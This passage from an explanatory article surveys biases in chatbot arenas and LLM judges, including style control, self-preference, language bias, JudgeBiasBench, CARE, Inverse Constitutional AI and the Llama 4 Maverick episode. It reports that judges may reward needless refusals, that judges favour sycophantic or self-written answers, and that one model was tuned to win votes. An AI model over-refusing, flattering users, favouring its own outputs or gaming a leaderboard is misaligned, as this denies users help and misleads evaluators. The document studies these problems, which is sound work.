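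Length and quality are especially hard to separate in one case from RSI Arena. The chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came last in the first round, with a median answer of 61 tokens. After training on the votes, its median answer was 508 tokens. Its deficit against NVIDIA's own version of the same model shrank from 386 points to 81 without style control, and from 207 to 35 with it. Style control thus removes about 130 points of the improvement and leaves about 170. The remaining improvement may come from better content, which a 61-token answer has little room for, or from an effect of length that the regression failed to remove.

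### Should style be adjusted away?

The best argument for adjusting is that style is easier to change than ability. A sentence in the prompt can be enough to change a model's style, as the AlpacaEval tests showed, and developers can train a model to use more bullet points without making it any more capable. If an unadjusted ranking rewards such changes, developers have a reason to make them. Zilinskas and colleagues raise this concern, though they can't measure the size of the effect with their data. Users can also get a different layout by asking for it, but they can't make a weak model more knowledgeable that way.

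However, people have to read the answers they get, and a clear layout makes reading easier. A meta-analysis of 103 studies, cited by Zilinskas and colleagues, found that headings, emphasis and similar signals on average helped people remember and apply material from instructional media. Choosing between two chatbots is a different activity, but the finding shows that formatting can have practical value. Tone also matters to someone who asks for comfort or a joke. LMArena lists tone, formatting and "emotional resonance" alongside helpfulness as parts of preference. Arena's only criterion is how well an answer fits a visitor's needs, and an answer that is easier to follow may fit them better.

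In the second round of RSI Arena, NVIDIA's version led the chatbot trained by GPT-6 Astra by 93 points before the style adjustment and trailed it by seven afterwards, which is effectively a tie. In a short extra round that Huang and colleagues ran for the leading models, people chose NVIDIA's answer in 39 of its 65 battles with the Astra-trained chatbot and the rival's in 18. The unadjusted result is the better guide to which chatbot people would rather use as it is. The adjusted result is more useful to a developer who plans to impose a house style on either model, provided that the models' answers remain equally good when their length and layout change. The regression depends on this assumption and provides no way to test it.

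Calling the adjusted score "substance" is therefore an overstatement, because the score still includes tone and vocabulary and may exclude useful detail. Whether the removed part is a bias depends on which of the earlier standards applies, and that can't be determined by regression. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings and stating what the adjustment removes. Readers can then see from the gap between a model's two ranks how much its position depends on the listed traits, without having to treat either rank as the true one.

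To find out how much formatting itself sways voters, an arena would have to show randomly chosen voters the same content with and without formatting. LMSYS said in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomised trials of length and Markdown. In September 2026, Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such an experiment.

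## Self-preference, refusals and other known biases

LLM judges often share voters' preference for length and formatting, but they can also show self-preference, the tendency to choose an answer they wrote over an equally good one from another model. Hiding the models' names doesn't prevent this. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that models can recognise their own text, and that those better at recognising it favour it more strongly.

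### Favouritism or a better answer?

A judge that often votes for its own answers may be right, because a strong model often writes the better answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers to separate justified votes from harmful ones. Stronger models voted for themselves more, but much of this preference was justified because their answers were better. The preference was harmful when a judge chose its own wrong answer. Most open-ended requests have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used verdicts from other models as the standard.

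Even when a model judge votes for its own wrong answer, it isn't necessarily favouring itself. A model that fails a maths problem will probably also struggle to mark answers to it, and might choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, test this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an inferior answer from another model, while keeping the question and the better answer the same. Favouritism is how much more often the judge votes for its own inferior answer than for the substitute.

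Suppose that a judge's answer is better on 60% of questions. The judge votes for itself on 90% of those questions and on 40% of the others, so it chooses its own answer 70% of the time:

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70.

The judge model seems to favour its own answers by 10 percentage points. But if it would choose another model's inferior answer 36% of the time, compared with 40% for its own, authorship accounts for only four percentage points on the questions it lost, or 1.6 points overall.

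Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after this control, and about half of the experiments no longer showed a statistically significant bias. But there is a pattern in the results that the average doesn't show. This table gives the results for the Qwen2.5 family of judges on AlpacaEval's instructions.

| Size of judge (billions of parameters) | Votes for its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
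|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| 14 | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| 32 | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

The smallest judge chose the inferior answer half the time, whoever wrote it. The largest made fewer mistakes, but it was about twice as likely to choose an inferior answer if it had written that answer. This may explain why *Beyond the Surface* found less self-preference in larger models. When Roytburg and colleagues reused that study's answers and accounted for poor judging, the trend reversed. Favouritism therefore seems to matter most in the larger models, which people are more likely to use as judges.

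### Twenty judges on equal-quality pairs

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead compare answers of about the same quality. They had 20 models answer 100 AlpacaEval prompts, and two other models, GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of ten. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones, seeing each pair in both orders.

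The measure is the share of pairs on which a judge chooses its own answer both times, minus a baseline from pairs that other models wrote. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer both times on 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, for a score of +0.307. At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.229, with 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, and nine significantly favoured other models' answers.

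The models that judged most accurately were not always the least biased. LongCat was the best of the 20 at choosing between answers of clearly different quality, with 87% correct, but it was also the most biased. Thirteen models got at least 80% of these easy comparisons right, but only three of them (DeepSeek-V3-0324, Grok 4 Fast and Kimi Linear) also had a bias below 0.08 in either direction.

The scores may reflect a judge's general style preferences as well as favouritism towards its own answers. Yang and colleagues intend their baseline to remove those preferences, but their formula counts each pair of outside answers twice, once with each answer as the "target", and a judge can consistently choose only one of the two. The baseline therefore equals half the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict stays the same when the order is reversed, whatever style the judge favours. If LongCat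 favours lists and writes many of them, that preference raises its score. A judge that writes plainly but favours elaborate answers would get a negative score, which is a possible alternative to the paper's suggestion that Claude overcorrects.

Which pairs count as "equal" also depends on the two scoring models. Human experts agreed with the equal and unequal labels 79.8% of the time on a deliberately difficult sample. This supports the method, but some "equal" pairs may still differ in quality.

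### Familiar wording

A judge might also favour its own answers because the wording is familiar. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity, meaning it is predictable to that model, so a general preference for predictable text would look like self-preference. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) explains that a judge may then also reward related models, including those trained on its output. Researchers call this preference leakage. It is hard to detect from outside because most developers don't disclose their training data.

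Rewording answers to reduce self-preference has given mixed results. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but that paraphrasing the whole answer could reverse the effect. They conclude that self-preference operates on several levels of meaning. A judge may, for instance, still recognise a conclusion it would have reached itself. But when Roytburg and colleagues applied their swap to the same reading-comprehension task, two of the three judges showed no excess preference for their own wrong answers. Some of the apparent self-preference that rewording changed may therefore have been ordinary difficulty in judging.

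### Answers in different languages

Language bias is a preference for an answer because of the language it is in. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on multiple-choice questions professionally translated into 14 languages. Each judge saw a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and one in another language, with instructions to ignore the language. The researchers then swapped the languages of the two answers. If a judge is right 85% of the time when the correct answer is in English but 65% when it is in Swahili, its preference for English is 20 percentage points.

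Most judges favoured English when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, Aya Expanse still almost always favoured English, while M-Prometheus, a judge trained for multilingual use, favoured the question's language.

Familiarity explains only part of this. In the cases that Zhou, Luo and colleagues examined, the correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9–16% of the variation. Adding language to the regression explained more of the variation, especially for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba. Human readers can also prefer a language they know better, which is a legitimate reason to choose an answer for their own use but not to judge it factually correct.

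### Refusals

*AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) compared votes from Chatbot Arena with verdicts from two model judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. Both judges rated ethical refusals, which decline a request by citing harm or safety, more favourably than people did. This difference did not appear for technical refusals, such as "I don't have access to live data".

This contrast suggests that the LLM judges respond to the moral reason for refusing and not just to an unhelpful answer, but it doesn't show whether the judges or the voters are biased. Arena's voters tend to dislike refusals, but the refused requests are their own, and Arena asks them which answer fits their needs. LLM judges didn't make the requests, but their developers have usually trained them to refuse similar ones, so they may favor even needless refusals. Deciding which verdict is right requires a separate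 assessment of whether the request was dangerous. Without one, a benchmark may reward excessive caution if it uses LLM judges, or penalize justified caution if it uses votes.

### Twelve biases in one test

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, use a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench to measure 12 types of bias in four groups: superficial quality, context, presentation and identity. The benchmark starts from pairs of answers in which people have already chosen the better one. For the superficial traits, a language model adds the trait to the weaker answer and removes it from the stronger one, while trying to change nothing else. A second model checks that the stronger answer is still better.

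The score is the share of a judge's originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the change. Counting only originally correct verdicts is meant to exclude pairs that the judge couldn't assess even before the change. For example, on the 351 pairs for confident wording, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave about 306 correct verdicts before the change, and about 18 of those, or 5.9%, became wrong. The table shows this score for three general models and a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2 (the version based on Llama 3.1 8B).

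| Change to the pair | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini | Skywork reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker answer is longer | 11.2 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 15.5 |
| Weaker answer has attractive formatting | 22.1 | 17.6 | 13.7 | 20.4 |
| Weaker answer sounds more confident | 5.9 | 11.6 | 10.3 | 6.3 |
| Weaker answer agrees with or flatters the user | 8.1 | 9.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |
| Weaker answer cites authorities | 3.1 | 10.6 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
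| Emotional tone favours the weaker answer | 5.5 | 6.7 | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| Weaker answer has more specific details | 1.7 | 10.0 | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| Prompt claims most people prefer the weaker answer | 19.5 | 15.1 | 8.8 | – |
| "Wait, let me think" appears before the weaker answer | 11.9 | 11.4 | 8.5 | – |
| Weaker answer moves to first place | 9.6 | 7.9 | 9.1 | – |
| Stronger answer states a gender | 10.3 | 8.9 | 18.9 | 15.2 |
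| Stronger answer states a race | 12.7 | 13.7 | 25.5 | 21.1 |

Length, formatting and position were the most persistent problems across all 18 judges in the study. Older and smaller judges did much worse. GPT-3.5 Turbo reversed 66.0% of its correct verdicts when the weaker answer became longer, and 39.7% when that answer agreed with the user.

These percentages overstate the effect of bias because, like the reversals in the swap test, they include random changes of verdict. Across the whole benchmark, Claude changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. Accuracy fell by between four and five points for DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, and by over 21 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The net change may understate the effect, since the check on the rewritten pairs removed those that another strong judge got wrong.

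The identity results need another control. To test for gender bias, the researchers put a statement such as "I am a woman" at the start of the stronger answer. A judge might lower the answer's score because the statement is irrelevant, whatever gender it mentions. Comparing it with an equally irrelevant statement, such as one about the weather, would help separate gender bias from a dislike of irrelevant text.

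### Confidence, agreement and citations in people

Assertiveness bias is a preference for confident wording whether or not the answer is right. The strongest judges in the table resist it fairly well. People show signs of it too. In the Arena votes that Findeis and colleagues analysed, confidence was associated with winning, though confidence overlapped with other traits. Confident wording can also be informative if a model is more often right when it sounds sure, so a test for this bias has to change the wording without changing the facts.

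Agreement bias, often called sycophancy bias, is the tendency to favor answers that support what the user already believes. In JudgeBiasBench's illustration, the user thinks 0.11 is larger than 0.9. One answer corrects the mistake and the other says the user is absolutely right. An LLM judge is an outsider to this exchange, but a voter on Arena is the person being corrected. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched their views, and that both people and reward models sometimes chose a convincing sycophantic answer over a correct one. A judge with no opinion at stake may therefore be a useful check on voters here, provided it knows the right answer.

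Authority bias is a preference for answers with citations or references, whether or not these support the claim. JudgeBiasBench tests it with invented sources, which misled three of the four judges in the table less often than most other changes did. The best-known human evidence comes from *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which analysed about 12,000 votes by people comparing chatbots that search the web. Voters favoured answers with more citations, even when the cited pages didn't directly support the claims. Checking a source takes time, and links look like evidence even to someone who never opens them. The votes are observational, however, so answers with many citations may also have appealed to voters for other reasons.

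### Remedies that helped and backfired

Soumik, whose padding tests showed that several judges reward empty length, tested nine ways of reducing bias on five judges. Some of the 375 test pairs present the same content in Markdown and in plain prose. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that a judge always chose the Markdown version, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 3.3 70B 0.40 and GPT-4o 0.10.

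The preference for Markdown formatting was the largest bias in the comparison. Two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time on 30 of the pairs, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human figure is only a rough standard, because there were just two annotators and they agreed with each other little more often than chance. The preference depended on the task. Claude always chose Markdown for maths, where layout can make steps easier to follow, but had no overall preference in creative writing.

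Soumik measured a position bias of at most 0.04, far below the rates in the earlier tests. But the two answers were identical and the judge could declare a tie, which is easy when the texts match word for word. The result is weak evidence about position bias between similar answers that differ in wording.

The remedies included asking twice with the order of the answers swapped, asking for step-by-step reasoning, and combining both with a scoring rubric. The table shows agreement with human verdicts on 400 MT-Bench pairs and with the correct verdicts on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse answer is superficially appealing.

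| Judge and test | No remedy | Order swapped | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, MT-Bench | 58.0% | 58.8% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, MT-Bench | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 65.0% | 66.5% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, LLMBar | 74.0% | 70.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o, LLMBar | 73.4% | 62.3% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, LLMBar | 66.5% | 60.0% | 70.5% | 53.5% |

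Swapping the order of the two answers made results worse on LLMBar because the procedure records a tie whenever the two verdicts conflict. One answer is always better in LLMBar, so every tie is a mistake. On MT-Bench, people had rated 24% of the pairs as ties, so a tie was sometimes right.

Judges that came to agree more with people did not always become less biased. The combined remedy gave Claude its largest gain in agreement on MT-Bench, but Claude's preference for Markdown rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and its slight preference for shorter answers became a slight preference for longer ones. GPT-4o's preference for longer answers rose from −0.04 to 0.28. Agreement and bias can rise together because people can favor the same traits.

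Step-by-step reasoning also has a mixed record against self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reported that it reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects after applying their control, including increases in Qwen models. Yang and colleagues had more success when they had the judge pick a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased judges. LongCat's fell by 69.9%, so the other three improved much less on average.

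Another approach is to retrain the judge. Zhou, Huang and colleagues trained judges on examples in which the wrong answer had an attractive but irrelevant trait. For one small judge, Qwen2.5 7B, the share of correct verdicts that became wrong when such a trait was added fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. But after training, it was more accurate on the altered pairs (77.4%) than on the originals (72.1%). It may have learned to treat confidence or citations as signs of a bad answer, because they always belonged to the wrong answer in training. Adding the same traits to the better answer would show whether one bias had replaced another.

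### Why a panel can share a bias

Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. If five judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. But suppose attractive formatting misleads all five on the same 20% of pairs, and they are independently right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Each judge is still right 70% of the time, but the majority is right only 79% of the time, and adding more judges like these cannot raise that above 80%.

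A panel of judges should reduce self-preference more than it reduces a bias towards Markdown, because each judge favours its own answers but most judges favour Markdown. *Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling* (Liu, Xu and colleagues) uses a group of models in this way to reduce self-preference. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) adjusts judges to reduce the disagreement between them. This can remove biases particular to one judge, but it doesn't correct errors that the judges share.

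Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to estimate what the judges share. They treat each score as a mixture of the answer's quality and hidden confounders, such as a liking for length, and infer both from the way the scores vary together. For numerical scores, the method has four steps:

1. Collect scores from many judges on the same answers.
2. Calculate how closely each pair of judges' scores are related after allowing for all the other judges. The result is a matrix, Θ.
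3. Split it into Θ = *S* − *L*. The matrix *S* contains direct links between particular judges, and *L* contains a few hidden factors that affect many judges.
4. Treat the strongest factor in *L* as quality and the others as confounders, then combine the scores using the weights for the quality factor.

The effects of quality and length on scores can be separated because some judges give length much more weight, relative to quality, than others do. If every judge gave the two the same relative weight, the scores would contain only one mixture of them, and no calculation could separate them.

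Step 4 also assumes that quality causes the strongest shared variation. If length mattered more to the judges, CARE would label length as quality. A small set of human ratings can help identify the right factor, though people may share the bias. The mathematical guarantee for this version also assumes that the hidden factors are independent, which is doubtful for length and quality because longer answers often contain more useful information.

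In tests with 11 to 20 small judges, CARE had the lowest error on all six scoring datasets. Its largest improvement over majority voting was 26.8%, but on the same dataset it was only 9% better than a simple average. On Chatbot Arena data it matched 58.0% of votes, while the average matched 55.1%. A second version, for categorical verdicts, did better on some datasets and worse on others. Choosing the wrong version can give worse results than majority voting. On one set of preferences, the numerical version matched only 54.3%, while majority voting matched 62.6%.

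Zhao and colleagues also used an existing dataset in which GPT-4 had added fake citations to answers, and measured how much the combined score changed on a ten-point scale. The change was 0.325 points with simple averaging and 0.233 with CARE, so CARE reduced the shared bias but left much of it.

CARE can detect a hidden influence that nobody has named, but it doesn't identify that influence. To interpret the factors, Zhao and colleagues compared them with six features they had chosen in advance, including length, numbered lists and citation marks. One factor in scores of peer reviews had a correlation of 0.49 with length, which makes length a plausible explanation. In a dataset about safety, the best match was also length, but the correlation was only 0.12, so the factor was mostly something else. JudgeBiasBench's 12 types are likewise limited to biases that somebody already suspected, so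 a judge could pass all 12 tests and still favour a trait that nobody has thought to include.

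## Finding unknown biases by asking language models to name traits

Researchers can look for biases that nobody has listed by showing a language model pairs of answers with the votes and asking what might explain the choices. Many of its suggestions will be wrong or trivial, so a program tests each one on a larger set of votes. This produces a list of traits in plain English that anyone can read and dispute. The quality of the list depends on the model that proposes the traits and the model that labels which answers have them.

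### Inverse Constitutional AI

In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, people write a short list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model applies it to decide which of two answers is better. Findeis and colleagues reversed this process in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. Their method starts from the decisions and searches for a constitution that would lead a language model to make the same ones. It has five steps:

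1. A language model reads one pair of answers and the recorded choice, and suggests rules of up to ten words that might explain it, such as "select the more polite output". A second prompt asks for rules that pick out bad answers, because a single prompt rarely produces both kinds.
2. Similar rules turn up many times in different words, so a program converts each rule into a vector and groups the rules that are close together.
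3. The program keeps one rule from each group, chosen at random.
4. A language model applies every remaining rule to every pair and records whether the rule favours the first answer, the second or neither. The program compares these verdicts with the real choices.
5. The program drops rules that don't help to predict the choices and rules that apply to less than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by the number of choices they get right minus the number they get wrong, and keeps the top few, usually five.

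As a check, a language model receives the constitution and a set of answer pairs without the original choices, and picks the answer in each pair that the constitution favours. The score is the share of picks that match the original choices.

When Findeis and colleagues skipped the testing in steps 4 and 5 and drew rules at random from the groups, the score fell on all four datasets they tried, in one case from 84% to 31%. A model's guesses about why people chose an answer are therefore of little use until someone tests them.

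### How well the constitutions reproduced the choices

The table shows how often a language model matched the original choices with and without a constitution, averaged over six runs. The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo for the synthetic data and GPT-4o for the rest.

| Data | Model alone | With the constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, matters of taste | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Synthetic, good answers preferred | 100.0% | 92.2% |
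| Synthetic, bad answers preferred | 0.0% | 84.4% |
| AlpacaEval, original choices | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed choices | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Arena, first user | 83.3% | 93.1% |
| Arena, second user | 88.9% | 94.4% |
| PRISM, group A | 58.3% | 77.2% |
| PRISM, group B | 57.1% | 61.5% |

Each synthetic dataset has 30 pairs and follows three known rules. The rules in the first are matters of taste, including cats over dogs and lemon ice cream over raspberry. The rules in the second favor truthful, helpful and polite answers, and the third reverses those choices.

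The reversed data give the best evidence that a constitution contains real information. Without one, the model kept choosing the good answers and got every pair in the third dataset wrong. On AlpacaEval, Findeis and colleagues wrote each constitution from 65 human choices and tested it on 65 others, so the gain in agreement from 27% to 66% doesn't come from memorising the pairs. But inverting the choices the model made without a constitution would have matched 72% of the reversed choices, more than the constitution did. GPT-3.5 Turbo, given the same constitutions, matched only 39%.

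The constitution made GPT-4o slightly less accurate on AlpacaEval's original choices. The model can already predict what people usually prefer, so a high score on these choices doesn't show that the principles are the right ones. This limits the test in the case that matters most for benchmarks, because most public votes resemble the preferences developers have already trained into their models.

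The Arena and PRISM results are weaker evidence because Findeis and colleagues tested each constitution on the same choices that produced it. The two Arena users cast only 12 and 9 votes, so the gains amount to about one extra vote for the first user and half a vote for the second. One of the first user's principles is to prefer responses with an accurate timeline of the Beatles, which fits a single conversation better than a general preference.

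For PRISM, they tried to explain why people born in one region (group A) ranked the model Mistral 7B unusually high, and why people born in another (group B) ranked Llama 2 7B unusually low. The constitutions suggested that group A liked concise answers and that group B often wanted more detail. But Mistral had won every pair for group A, so any rule that picks out Mistral's style would score well, whoever voted. Comparing these pairs with other people's choices between the same models would show whether group A differs in its taste for brevity.

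A list of principles also doesn't specify what to do when they conflict, such as when one answer is more concise but the other has more examples. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of applying the same principles. In one, an LLM judge read the whole list and chose an answer. In the other, each principle counted as one vote and the majority won. The two methods agreed on only 73% of pairs. The model used to apply the principles also mattered, since votes from different models agreed 73% of the time, compared with 81% for votes from the same model. A constitution therefore doesn't fully describe the voters unless it includes a rule for combining its principles.

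### A search through 13,000 choices

Each principle can be tested separately, so looking for biases doesn't require a complete constitution. Findeis and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini generate and test 400 candidate principles on 1,000 choices, half from Arena and half from PRISM. They picked out the suspicious ones by hand and tested those on about 13,000 choices. For each principle, the table shows how often people chose the answer it favours, among the pairs it applies to. A dash means there were fewer than 50 such pairs.

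| "Select the response that ..." | AlpacaEval | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| provides a numbered list | 73.4% | 62.3% | 71.6% |
| is overly lengthy | 52.2% | 57.1% | 57.7% |
| takes a definite stance without nuance | 58.6% | 57.1% | 49.1% |
| puts neutrality before information | – | 40.8% | 58.0% |
| contains redundant information | – | 39.7% | 35.1% |
| is overly general and vague | 30.4% | 26.8% | 26.1% |

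The preferences for length and lists were already known, but the result for neutrality is less familiar. Arena's voters tended to reject answers that put neutrality before information, while PRISM's annotators tended to choose them. PRISM's conversations are mostly about values and controversial subjects, where a neutral answer may be more appropriate, so the two groups don't necessarily have different tastes.

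People also chose "overly lengthy" answers more than half the time but redundant ones much less often. This suggests they liked the extra content, or at least didn't notice the repetition. GPT-4o-mini labeled which answers were redundant, so that row would not include padding it missed.

The redundancy result also shows that a short constitution can be unstable. The best-scoring constitution for AlpacaEval's original choices began with a principle to select answers with redundant information. In the larger test, GPT-4o-mini found that this principle applied to only about 47 AlpacaEval pairs, and people had chosen the redundant answer in 45% of them. The principle had probably fitted a quirk of the 65 training pairs, or how a different model judged redundancy.

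### VibeCheck

In *VibeCheck*, Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) first look for differences between two models and then use the votes. They call a trait a "vibe" and define it as a scale, such as formal to friendly. GPT-4o reads small batches of prompts with both models' answers and proposes scales on which the models differ. Two cheaper models then score each pair of answers as 1, 0 or −1, depending on which answer is further along the scale. Each model judges every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as 0.

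VibeCheck discards a trait if the two scoring models barely agree about it, or if its average score is close to zero, which means it doesn't distinguish the two chatbots. One logistic regression then uses the remaining traits to predict which model wrote an answer, and another uses them to predict the vote. GPT-4o then proposes more traits based on the pairs that the first regression misclassified. The process usually runs for three rounds.

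Dunlap and colleagues used this method to study why Meta's Llama 3 70B did about as well on Arena as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which beat it on conventional tests. Llama used more formatting, examples and humour, and it commented less on ethics. Voters tended to favour answers with more emphasis, more humour and less commentary on ethics. Humour was associated with winning on writing prompts but with losing on science and coding prompts.

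The discovered traits identified which model wrote an answer 80% of the time but predicted the vote only 61% of the time. A list of ten common traits that GPT-4o had written in advance identified the model 72% of the time and predicted votes about as well as the discovered traits. The search therefore described the models better but revealed little more about the voters.

This is partly due to how VibeCheck selects traits. Suppose Llama gives the funnier answer in half of the pairs, GPT-4 gives it in the other half, and voters always choose the funnier answer. Humour then explains every vote, but its average score is zero, so VibeCheck drops it. Inverse Constitutional AI would keep humour because it ranks principles by how well they match the voters' choices.

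Comparing models can still control for one important confounder, the accuracy of the final answer. Dunlap and colleagues kept only the maths problems that both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B had answered correctly, and LLM judges still favoured GPT-4o in 76% of cases. Overexplained steps were associated with losing, and mathematical notation with winning. However, GPT-4o was one of the two judges, so self-preference may account for part of its lead.

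### Feedback Forensics and its measure of strength

Feedback Forensics, the toolkit that Findeis and colleagues released in 2025, can search for new traits with the Inverse Constitutional AI pipeline, but its published results mostly use a fixed list of 40 traits. The researchers took these from earlier studies, online discussions and the two discovery methods. Gemini 2.5 Flash labels which answer in each pair shows more of a trait. The toolkit then compares these labels with the votes, or with the identity of the model that wrote each answer.

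Its main measure is

strength = Cohen's kappa × relevance.

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the labelling model found a difference on the trait. Cohen's kappa is the agreement between two sets of labels after allowing for chance. With two options and a random order of answers, chance agreement is 0.5, so

kappa = (agreement − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5).

Suppose a trait differs in 600 of 1,000 pairs, and voters chose the answer with more of it in 420 of those 600. Agreement is 0.7, kappa is 0.4 and relevance is 0.6, so the strength is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Subtracting the 180 disagreements from the 420 agreements and dividing by 1,000 gives the same result. Strength is therefore the count that Inverse Constitutional AI uses to rank its principles, divided by the total number of pairs.

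For the Arena votes from 2024, separating the two factors changes how the strengths look.

| Trait | Relevance | Kappa | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| More verbose | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| More factually correct | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| More concise | 0.47 | −0.20 | −0.09 |
| More avoidant tone | 0.11 | −0.66 | −0.07 |
| Refuses to answer | 0.07 | −0.75 | −0.05 |
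| More offensive | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.01 |

Verbosity has a higher strength than correctness because answers nearly always differ in length. When the labelling model marked one answer as more correct, voters chose that answer about two thirds of the time, whereas they chose the longer answer 58% of the time. The measure ranks traits by their influence on the whole dataset, which is useful for finding out what affects leaderboard rankings. It can also understate strong reactions to rare traits. Voters chose the refusal only about one time in eight, but refusal has a strength of just −0.05 because it is rare.

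In an extreme example, offensive answers won 87% of the 70 Arena comparisons to which the trait applied, perhaps because some users ask to be insulted. They usually lost in MultiPref, the dataset with several kinds of annotator. PRISM's annotators differed less sharply from Arena's voters. They favoured politeness (a strength of 0.15, against 0.01 on Arena) and mentions of ethical considerations (0.13, against zero).

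In MultiPref, the experts' weaker preference for verbosity extends to formatting and formal language.

| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30 to 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22 to 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.13 | 0.17 |

Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo may follow simpler rules than experts do. But experts would also have lower strengths if they disagreed with one another more often, for any reason. GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts could also agree more with the trait labels because language models produced both and may interpret text in similar ways.

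The toolkit can also track how models change. Findeis and colleagues gave 500 Arena prompts to ten models and compared each answer with GPT-4o's. GPT-5 Chat used much more bold and italic text than GPT-4o (a strength of 0.69). Its successor, GPT-5.1 Chat, used less than GPT-4o (−0.50) and was far less wordy (−0.85). Gemini 2.5 Pro often complimented the user's question (0.55), but Gemini 3 Pro did not (−0.03). The largest gap between two ChatGPT models averaged 0.26 across the 40 traits, twice the figure for Claude or Gemini.

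### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta publicly released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Arena had tested a related model, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, and users soon noticed that the two behaved differently. In a statement that Willison reproduced on 8 April, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customised to appeal to human preferences. Arena published more than 2,000 of its battles, added the public version to the site and changed its policies for developers.

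Findeis and colleagues used the published battles to measure the differences after the experimental model was no longer available. They gave the same prompts to the public version and had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare the two versions' answers. A positive strength in the table means the Arena version showed more of the trait.

| Trait | Arena version against public version | Association with votes on Arena, 2024 |
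|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 | 0.16 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| More enthusiastic tone | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| More active engagement with the user | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| More personal pronouns | 0.94 | −0.01 |
| More formal language | −0.37 | 0.03 |
| More concise | −0.75 | −0.09 |

A strength of 0.97 means the Arena version was wordier in almost every pair. In 2024, voters tended to reward length and bold text, but enthusiasm, engagement and personal pronouns had little or no association with winning. Those three traits may have become more popular by 2025, or they may have been side effects of training for something else. The comparison doesn't show which differences between the two versions won votes.

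The episode drew attention to how developers choose the models they enter. *The Leaderboard Illusion* identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on Arena shortly before the release of Llama 4, and another 16 on Arena's vision leaderboard. Google tested ten on the main site over the same three months.

Developers could choose to publish only the best of these scores, so luck could raise the published score even if every variant was equally good. The 95% margin of error after 1,000 votes is roughly 22 points, which means a standard error of about 11. The best of 27 identical models would score about two standard errors too high on average, so luck alone would add about 22 points. The researchers tested this on a small scale by entering two identical copies of their own model, Aya Vision 8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them, although the margins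 of error overlapped.

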